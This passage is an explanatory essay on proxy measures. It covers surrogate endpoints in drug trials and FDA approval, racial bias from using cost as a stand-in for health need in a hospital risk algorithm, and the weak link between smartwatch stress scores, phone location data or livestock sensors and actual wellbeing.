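The statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, turned that requirement into a formal criterion, published in the same month that CAST stopped the two drugs. He defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether the treatments differ is also a valid test of whether they differ in the true outcome. To make this usable, he proposed two conditions. The surrogate must carry some information about the outcome, as extra beats do. And once the surrogate's history is known, the treatment must carry no further information:

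death rate, given the surrogate's history and the treatment = death rate, given the surrogate's history alone

Under the *Prentice criterion*, extra heartbeats count as a surrogate for death only if two heart patients with identical Holter recordings since the trial began have the same risk of dying, even when one takes flecainide and the other a placebo. This means the drug can affect the risk of death only through changes that appear in the recording. If the criterion had held in CAST, and fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk, the patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo.

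A measurement can therefore be a surrogate only for a particular outcome and a particular set of treatments. Prentice gives the example of smoking history, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

The main objection is that researchers can rarely verify the second condition. Checking it requires data on both the surrogate and the true outcome under the treatment, which means running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Even then, researchers have to show that no difference remains between the treatments, and a small study may miss one that exists. Fleming and DeMets say that validation usually requires pooling many trials, because it takes far more patients than a typical treatment trial. They add that it requires a detailed understanding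 of the disease and of everything the drug does, which researchers seldom have. A new drug may have a new side effect, so evidence from older drugs only partly applies to it. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea's potential.

Fleming and DeMets collected cases in which a surrogate and the outcome came apart:

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
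| Quinidine for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 50% in normal rhythm after a year, against 25% without it | 2.9% died, against 0.8% |
| Milrinone for heart failure | The heart pumped more blood and patients could exercise more | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Sodium fluoride for osteoporosis | Bone density in the lower spine rose 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 on placebo |
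| Interferon gamma for an inherited immune disorder | No detectable change in the ability to kill bacteria | 70% fewer serious infections |

Fluoride made bones denser but also more brittle. A surrogate can also fail to reflect a real benefit, as it did in the interferon trial. The researchers had originally planned a trial too short to measure anything but the surrogate, and that measure alone would have led them to discard a treatment that worked.

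These are chosen examples, so they do not show how often surrogates fail. A review of 16 large AIDS trials is more informative. The surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death in eight trials, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of them. The count also improved in six of the eight trials where treatment did not slow progression. So treatment helped patients in seven of the 13 trials with a good CD4 result, or 54%, compared with 50% of all 16 trials.

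### Surrogates that have held up

HIV also provides one of the better surrogates, *viral load*, which is the amount of the virus's genetic material (RNA) in the blood. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that a new class of drugs, protease inhibitors, lowered it too briefly to help patients. Drug combinations that suppress the virus for years have since made HIV a condition people can live with. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* now lists undetectable HIV RNA as grounds for traditional approval, which by law requires a surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit". Viral load has an advantage over a count of extra beats because the virus itself causes the disease. A drug that lowers viral load could still do harm in some other way, so researchers also have to monitor side effects in trials.

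Cholesterol has a more mixed record. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered it by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. The surrogate was the same in both cases, but the treatments differed in how much they lowered cholesterol and in their other effects.

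The best argument for accepting an imperfect surrogate is that patients may die while researchers wait for a better answer. In 1992 the FDA introduced *accelerated approval* for serious conditions. It allows a drug onto the market if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, received cancer drugs early through approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, and that they gained about 76,000 years of life in total.

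Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use in which it had not been shown to affect survival, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The policy added many years of life in total, but a good surrogate result was weak evidence that a drug would help an individual patient.

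### How regulators use surrogates now

Surrogates have become the usual basis for approving cancer drugs in the United States. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 FDA approvals. The share based on trials with overall survival as the main endpoint fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the surrogate-based approvals in recent years were regular approvals, without the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires.

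Strong evidence that the surrogates work is often missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that the FDA's table contains more than 200 surrogates but does not give the strength of the evidence for any of them. It also cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA had tested surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of those studies found a strong correlation with overall survival. MDedge reports that Wallach's research group found no pooled analysis of trials for 59% of the surrogates it examined for chronic diseases other than cancer.

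The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. The appraisals considered 37 surrogates but gave a measured association with the final outcome for only six, with correlations ranging from 0.40 to 0.95. Germany's equivalent body recommends that the lower end of the correlation's margin of error exceed 0.85.

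A surrogate may be valid even if no study has validated it, and patients care about more than survival. Survival can also be hard to interpret, because patients whose cancer returns may go on to other treatments that obscure the effect of the first. Still, weak evidence is a poor reason to skip the confirmatory trial. Confirmatory trials do not always settle the question either. Naci and colleagues note that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the later trial also relied on a surrogate.

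The FDA's rule for osteoporosis drugs is stricter. A company can use bone density to show that its drug works in men, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Fluoride, which raised bone density but increased fractures, would have failed the fracture requirement.

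## Health spending as a stand-in for health need

Many American hospitals and health insurers run *high-risk care management* programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates from 2019, this kind of software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

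*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. Its scores predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, and the software used predicted cost as a proxy for that need, much as a drug trial uses a surrogate endpoint as a proxy for survival.

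### What the score decided

Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether each patient would benefit.

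The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. Its developers chose total medical spending over the following year as the *label*, the recorded outcome that the algorithm learned to predict from data on past patients.

Health spending was a convenient stand-in for health need. Sicker people generally use more care, and insurers already have precise records of what they paid for it, whereas health has no single agreed measure.

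### Accurate about cost, wrong about health

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance. The researchers checked whether the score was *calibrated* across races, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. It came close for cost but not for health:

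| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

In other words:

average cost, given score and race ≈ average cost, given score alone

average illness, given score and race ≠ average illness, given score alone

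Developers normally checked only how well their algorithms predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries judged accuracy the same way when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one. A good result on that test gave false reassurance to a hospital that used the score to find sick people.

Comparing the two groups' average scores would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients scored slightly higher on average (52nd percentile, against 50th). They also cost about 12% more, but that was far too small an increase for their extra illness, as they had 58% more active illnesses (1.9 each, against 1.2).

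A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect reference measure because it includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on other studies, differences of that size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

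To see how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without it. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally healthy. Among patients above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital would automatically identify for extra help, the swaps raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

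The simulation used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, which no software could have known exactly in advance. So 46.5% shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect a better algorithm to reach that figure.

### How the label introduced the error

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

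The study did not establish how much each possible cause contributed. Insured patients may still miss appointments because they live far from a clinic, lack transport or can't leave work or children. Some studies show that doctors perceive Black patients differently, and others show that Black patients trust the health system less. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

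An invented example shows how unequal spending affects the score. Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions. Anna lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, so her insurer spends $2,000 a year on each condition. Beth works shifts and misses appointments, so her insurer spends $1,600 a year on each. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| | Conditions | Cost next year | Predicted cost | Error in predicting cost | Gets a place |
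|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $6,400 | $6,400 | $0 | No |

The model predicts both women's costs perfectly, yet it ranks two equally ill people differently. Beth would need a fifth condition to get a place. A better learning method or more training data could not fix this, because the model's cost predictions are already exact. If the developers trained the same model to predict the number of conditions, it would predict four for both women.

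The model can reproduce the difference without data on race, because last year's bills show that Beth uses less care than Anna. Developers could remove past spending and give the model only the patients' conditions. If patients like Anna and Beth were equally common, its best prediction would then be $7,200 for each. The model would now be off by $800 on each woman's cost, but it would treat the two alike.

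Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found the same effect in synthetic patient records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate the patterns in the real ones. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 pieces of information about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

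They proved a general condition for this. In a simple linear case, an additional input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. It also makes them worse if it predicts the proxy but has no relation to the true outcome, as with Anna's and Beth's past spending. Developers can check in their data how the input relates to the proxy, but if they have never measured the true outcome, they have to make assumptions about how the input relates to it.

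### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of label directly. They trained three new models in the same way, without race, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remainder. Only the label differed. Avoidable costs were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
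|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. For example, the models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions were almost equally good at predicting avoidable costs, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the second. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have thought the choice of label mattered little.

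The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is strong confirmation, because the data came from far beyond one hospital and the company had no obvious reason to want that result.

The researchers' first suggested fix was to keep the same patients, inputs and training process but replace the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The score was likely to improve on a measure of health because the new label included health. The 84% figure measures a change in how the score ranked patients, not whether any of them became healthier.

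### What the researchers could see

Companies usually keep algorithms like this one closed. Outsiders can sometimes show that the results differ between groups, but without the training label and the inputs they have to guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, along with the scores and the patients' later costs and medical records. If they had only had insurance payments, they would have found a well-calibrated score. The medical records let them find the health gap, and knowing the label made it easier to explain.

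They also had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and they signed no confidentiality agreement. Privacy rules prevented them from publishing the patients' records, so they released the synthetic version along with their code.

### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth Group replied, correctly, that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". An organisation that pays for care has good reasons to forecast spending. Some hospitals had contracts that made them bear part of the financial risk for their patients, and the Star Tribune reported that they used software like Impact Pro to manage those contracts. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that cost was a reasonable label, because the programmes existed partly to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings.

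Even for a hospital concerned only with its budget, though, total cost was a doubtful target. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Targeting avoidable costs would therefore suit the budget better, and it also served the medical aim. The model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the one trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%), and its top group included about 50% more Black patients.

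*From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues that insurers can use predicted spending to help set prices and financial reserves, but that predicted spending alone may be inappropriate for identifying who would benefit from extra care.

Optum also called the researchers' conclusions misleading, Healthcare Finance News reported, because hospitals were supposed to consider much other information besides the cost model. Doctors could in principle have corrected the score, but in the study hospital they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

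On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner told UnitedHealth Group to either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

Predicting health instead of cost still does not identify the patients whom a care programme would help most. Those patients should get the programme, but they are not always the sickest. Some of the sickest may already have excellent care, and others may be too ill for better coordination to make much difference. To predict benefit directly, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would do with the programme and without it. Like the heart doctors who relied on extra beats, it would need evidence about the treatment's effect as well as about who was at risk.

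### Later work on label choice

Two of the original researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The usual accuracy test compares predictions with the label, so it cannot reveal a fault in the label itself. They gave further examples from health care of algorithms that reproduce racial bias because their developers trained them on a badly measured proxy.

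Predicting cost does not always produce a racial gap. The consulting firm Milliman sells cost-predicting scores that leave out past spending and make little use of procedure codes. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two of the firm's models on 135,247 Black Medicare patients and an equal number of White Medicare patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 21.7. The other model also showed almost no difference.

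Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past spending helped, which fits what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later found. But their data also differed from the hospital's. Black patients in the Medicare sample had about as many recorded conditions as White patients (9.4 versus 9.3) and cost about 7% more. The group averages did not show Beth's situation, equal illness with lower spending, so a cost label was less likely to mislead. The company was also testing its own product, using conditions that doctors had recorded in insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that the test would miss a gap in undiagnosed illnesses.

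Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reanalyzed the synthetic data from the 2019 study, converting the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, was close to the observed average of 1.36. But predictions were on average 0.78 too low for the third of records from patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for everyone else. That group included about half of the Black patients' records, compared with a third of the White patients'.

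Within the group, the score also underestimated conditions by more for Black patients than for White patients, so Black patients' greater concentration there did not fully explain the disparity. Modenesi and colleagues then built two models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict cost or health. Switching from cost to health narrowed the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men's, which a check by race alone would have missed. The health-trained model had no gap between women and men.

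A well-chosen label can also correct an existing measure. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but some groups of patients report more pain than others with the same grade. Slides published by the National Academies describe an algorithm that learned to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays instead of copying the doctors' grades. Its predictions accounted for much of the difference in pain between these groups because the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out.

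Guidance for developers now addresses the choice of label. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells them to write down, before using any data, what an ideal algorithm would predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can compare labels with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the less biased label in the health-cost data from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. All such comparisons need some record of health besides spending because, as Modenesi and colleagues point out, an audit that uses only the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

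## Activity and heart rate as stand-ins for wellbeing

Hospitals used spending to judge patients' health partly because they already had precise records of it. Movement and heart rate are similarly convenient, since a watch, phone or collar can record them all day at little cost. People use these records to judge how a person or an animal is doing.

That judgement depends on two separate questions. Does the sensor record the movement or the pulse correctly? And does the movement or the pulse show how the wearer is faring? The first question is about accuracy and the second is about construct validity. For a watch that measures the pulse, the chain looks like this:

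wellbeing → heart rate → reading

If wellbeing affects the reading only through heart rate, and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the two links:

r(wellbeing, reading) = r(wellbeing, heart rate) × r(heart rate, reading)

Suppose a sensor's readings correlate 0.95 with true heart rate, but heart rate correlates only 0.20 with how people feel. The readings then correlate 0.19 with how people feel, and a perfect sensor would raise that only to 0.20. A terrible sensor would also give 0.19 if heart rate closely tracked how people feel, so a weak correlation between readings and feelings does not show which link is weak. Investigators have to check each link separately. They can compare the sensor with a better instrument, and heart rate with other evidence of how the wearer feels.

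### A watch and four surveys a day

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared 781 students' reports of how they felt with passive sensor data. The study is part of a larger project to build an early warning system for depression among students in the Netherlands. If a watch could show who was stressed or exhausted, researchers would not have to keep interrupting people with questions.

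Each student wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 fitness tracker on the wrist for 85 days. In four phone surveys a day, the students rated the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Each morning they also rated "Last night, I slept well". With an extra survey on Sundays, each student could complete up to 352 surveys.

The watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, calculated from heart rate, the variation in the time between heartbeats, and movement. Garmin describes scores above 75 as high stress, but the published information about the score is too vague for anyone to reproduce the calculation. The watch also estimated hours slept and gave a "body battery" score, which is supposed to show how much energy the wearer has left.

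Some people have a fast pulse all the time, so the researchers mainly compared each student with himself or herself. They averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each survey and fitted a model that, in simplified form, was:

watch score = student's usual score + b × (rating now − student's average rating) + effect of time of day + error

If the watch tracked how students felt, *b* would be large. The table gives *b* in ordinary units and in standardised form. The standardised *b* is the number of standard deviations the watch measure changes when the student's rating changes by one standard deviation.

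| | Stress | Tiredness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch measure | Stress score | Body battery | Hours asleep |
| Students analysed | 730 | 781 | 709 |
| Change in the watch measure per extra point on the 7-point rating | +0.49 points | −1.55 points | +20 minutes |
| Standardised association | 0.026 | −0.082 | 0.26 |
| Variance explained, with time of day in the model | 13% | 30% | not used |
| Variance explained, without time of day | 0.1% | 5% | 6.5% |

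If a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed, the stress score would rise by about 3 points out of 100 on average. Between the morning and evening surveys, it rose by about 23 points regardless of how the student felt. This explains the drop from 13% to 0.1% in the table. The model could predict the stress score moderately well, but nearly all of its accuracy came from the time of day.

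The battery score tracked tiredness a little better. The association is negative, as expected, because a tired person should have a low score. But over the day people get more tired and the score falls, so some of the 5% probably reflects the time of day.

Only sleep showed a solid association, and even there the two measures differ, since a person can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly. A commenter on the blog the5krunner suggested another reason for caution: people who wear a watch tend to repeat its figure when asked how they slept.

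The stress result did not depend on how the researchers processed the data. They tried 15 time windows, ranging from 15 minutes to four hours and placed before, around or after each survey. The change per rating point stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the highest stress score in the window instead of the average helped only slightly.

The project excluded students who had moderate to high levels of depression or were in treatment for it, as well as people with some other mental health problems or moderate to severe suicidal thoughts. The remaining students were mostly calm, with an average stress rating of 2.4 out of 7, and associations are harder to detect when ratings vary little. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary days in fairly healthy students, but much weaker evidence about what the watch would record in someone becoming seriously ill, which an early warning system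 has to detect. The association was no stronger or weaker in students with more depressive symptoms at the start, but few participants, if any, had severe symptoms.

### Did a quarter of wearers get opposite readings?

Leiden University's press release *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) summed up the study's finding by saying that students rarely reported stress when their watches indicated it. FIT Tech, a fitness trade publication, went further, quoting Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, as saying that "in a quarter of cases, the watch gave the opposite result". The same words appear in Leiden University's summary of an article in the newspaper Der Standard, so they may be a summariser's wording and not Fried's.

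Siepe and colleagues give no such figure, writing only that the association was negative for "a substantial amount of individuals". Their model allows a rough check. It treats the students' individual associations as a bell curve with a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29, and about 35% of that curve lies below zero. This kind of model pulls uncertain estimates for individual students towards the average, so the share with a negative estimate would be lower than 35% and could well be about a quarter.

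Even so, that would be a quarter of students, not a quarter of readings. The readings also weren't "opposite" in any useful sense. For a student one standard deviation below the mean, the stress score fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 for each extra point of felt stress, so assuming the reverse of what the watch showed would be no better than ignoring it.

### Sensor error or the wrong variable

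The stress score relies on *heart rate variability*, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall when the body is aroused. A common measure is RMSSD, the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. If three gaps last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −60, and RMSSD is about 55 milliseconds. A wrist sensor has to time every beat precisely to measure RMSSD accurately, which is harder than counting beats per minute.

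There are good reasons to doubt that it does. the5krunner's *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (2026) describes a study that compared a Garmin device over a whole day with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical signal directly. The two agreed tolerably while people sat, lay down or slept, but much less well when they walked, stood or just shifted position. For some people, the device's RMSSD was wrong by more than 100 milliseconds, and it could be too high or too low.

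The same blog had already criticised the student study on this point in the5krunner's *Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress* (2025). It argued that nobody outside Garmin and its algorithm supplier had checked the variability readings of the Vivosmart 4, a 2018 model, and that the researchers should have done so on a small group first. The criticism is fair because, without such a check, the study alone cannot show whether the watch misread the heart or the heart was a poor guide to stress.

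Two other studies of Garmin's score suggest that a better sensor would not have been enough. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study in which sixty people wore a Vivosmart 4 and an electrocardiogram chest strap while they rested and while they did mentally stressful tasks. Garmin's score differed between rest and stress, and it correlated with the heart rate and heart rate variability calculated from the strap. But the score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt. Plain heart rate had the strongest association of all the bodily measures.

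Garmin's calculation therefore seems to lose some of the pulse's information about felt stress. But heart rate may still be a poor measure of stress in everyday life, where a fast pulse has many more possible causes, such as running for a bus or meeting a friend. Those causes were absent in the laboratory, so the stressful task was the likely reason people's hearts sped up.

The other study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, followed 95 healthy students in the Netherlands, who reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Garmin's "Stress Score" rose with positive emotions of moderate or high intensity, fell when students felt calm or relaxed, and showed no association with negative emotions. Random sensor error could weaken every association, but it is very unlikely to explain why the score was associated only with pleasant feelings. The researchers concluded that the name "Stress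 Score" was incorrect and misled consumers.

These studies suggest that movement makes heart rate variability readings unreliable during the day, and that even an accurate reading reflects arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant.

### What defenders of the watches say

The student study produced headlines about useless smartwatches, and reviewers objected. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* argued that the watch measures physiological stress, which exercise and excitement also cause, and that its makers never designed it to record mood. Another maker, Google, says much the same in *How Fitbit can help you measure stress*, which describes an alert, based on heart rate, sweat and skin temperature, for moments of "physical stress or excitement". A wearer might get this alert after winning a promotion or after losing the car keys.

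Arousal is real, and a person may not notice it. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which heart rates and stress scores measured by the Vivosmart 4 stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch presumably detected an immune response that they could not feel. Such a score might be useful to someone who wants to know how hard their body is working.

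But accepting this defence means accepting that the number does not measure what most buyers would take "stress" to mean. A low score is also little reassurance, because a person who is miserable but physically calm, lying on the sofa all afternoon, could get one.

Better sensors may help somewhat. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of studies of college students from 2020 to 2025, found that the most informative signal was the skin's electrical activity, which changes with sweating. The Vivosmart's stress score does not use it. But most of the studies had small, uniform samples, and many used laboratory recordings in which each person was either stressed or not. Google's alert uses sweat but still groups stress with excitement.

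A more serious objection is that the students' ratings are also an imperfect measure of stress. One question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and two students who feel the same may give different numbers. Many students gave low ratings most of the time, which left little variation for the watch to track. the5krunner thought the statement "I feel stressed right now" was too vague to be useful. A reader replied in the comments that the everyday meaning was what mattered, because ordinary users would understand the word on the watch in the same way.

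In *Making Sense of Wearables Data*, Altini points out that stress, readiness and recovery have no objective reference. He advises users to be sceptical of scores for them and to look at simpler measurements, such as those of resting physiology.

A student's own rating, even an imprecise one, is a closer measure of how the student feels than a pulse is. Faults in the ratings may explain part of the weak result for stress, but probably not most of it, because poor ratings would also have weakened the results for sleep and tiredness. The same students answered the same kind of question about sleep, and the association for sleep was ten times as strong as the one for stress.

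The watch's stress scores had a fault that did not show in the averages. About 57% of the scores lay between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin treats as rest, and there was a cut-off at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. One possibility is that Garmin does not want to tell customers too often that they are stressed, which might make the watch more pleasant to own but not more accurate.

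Fried doubts that researchers should call wearable data "objective", but he recommends combining it with people's own reports, which he thinks would give a fuller picture than either source alone.

### Phone location and depression

Researchers have tried to detect depression from movement as well as from the pulse. People with depression often go out less, and a phone automatically records where its owner goes. These records could help find people who never ask for treatment.

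Early results were encouraging. Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, tracked 48 college students for ten weeks. Students who varied their locations less, spread their time less evenly among places or kept a less regular daily rhythm tended to have more severe depressive symptoms. The correlations were between −0.43 and −0.46, which is strong for research of this kind.

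Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, asked whether such results would hold outside a campus. They used location data from the mood-tracking app MindDoc for 57 students at one university and 5,262 users across the United States. Both groups answered the app's questions about their symptoms for two weeks. They then trained models to separate people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none.

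They measured success by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with symptoms than to a randomly chosen person without them. Random guessing would give 0.50 and a perfect model 1.00.

| Information used by the model | 57 students | 5,262 US users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic details | 0.60 | 0.59 |
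| All three | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Among the US users, age, education and other demographic details were slightly more informative about mood than location history. The phones may have recorded locations well enough in both groups, but those locations were more informative about mood in one group than in the other.

An obvious explanation is that students on one campus lead similar lives. If most of them walk to the same lectures, a student who stays home stands out. Across a whole country, people may stay home because they work remotely, have a new baby or lack transport. If this explanation is right, a separate model for each type of person should restore the accuracy.

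Müller and colleagues trained models on groups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and whether people lived in a town or the countryside, and by pairs of these traits. The AUCs averaged 0.52 and never exceeded 0.65. Grouping people by similar movement patterns did not help either, nor did keeping only the users with the most location data.

Broad lifestyle differences like these therefore do not fully explain the drop. The original figure may also have been partly luck. With only 57 students, a few unusual ones can change the result a great deal. Adding more information to the student model also lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.72, which the researchers took as a possible sign that it had fitted quirks of the sample.

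Phones and models have improved in the several years since this research, but the evidence was slow to catch up with the early hopes. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues noted in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (2024) that nobody had yet pooled the studies in a meta-analysis, and they set out to do so. They asked separately whether people who move less are more depressed than other people, and whether a given person moves less when their own symptoms get worse. An early warning system can work only if the second is true.

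*Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition* hints at what location does measure. In a small group of older adults, movement patterns were associated with depression (a correlation of 0.39 in size) and more strongly with taking part in community life (0.51). The researchers had tested many associations, some of which would look significant by chance, and only the one with community life remained significant after they corrected for this. That makes sense, because a phone can record a trip to a club meeting fairly directly, whereas mood affects location only through what a person decides to do.

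### Sensors on cows and pigs

Farm animals cannot answer survey questions, so the second link in the chain is even harder to check. Farmers can now buy collars, ear tags, cameras and scales that monitor each animal continuously, which is called *precision livestock farming*. Supporters hope these devices will also show how well the animals are living, which inspectors currently judge on occasional visits.

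*A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (Stygar, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) found 129 sensor products on sale for dairy cattle in spring 2020. Only 18 (14%) had published *external validation*, meaning tests on herds other than those used to develop the product. The proportion was highest for accelerometers, which record movement, at 30%, compared with 10% for cameras and 7% for boluses, which sit in the cow's stomach.

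Validation was less common among technologies for pigs. Gómez, Stygar and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production*, found 83 products, of which 5% had been externally validated. Including tests on the developers' own animals raised the figure to 14%.

A product without a published study may still work. Companies may test their sensors without publishing the results, and both reviews counted only English-language articles in scientific journals. But a farmer cannot rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. Even among the 42 dairy studies that met the reviewers' standard, a third had an author who had helped develop the product or represented the company that sold it, and two-thirds took place on research farms, where conditions are easier to control than on working farms.

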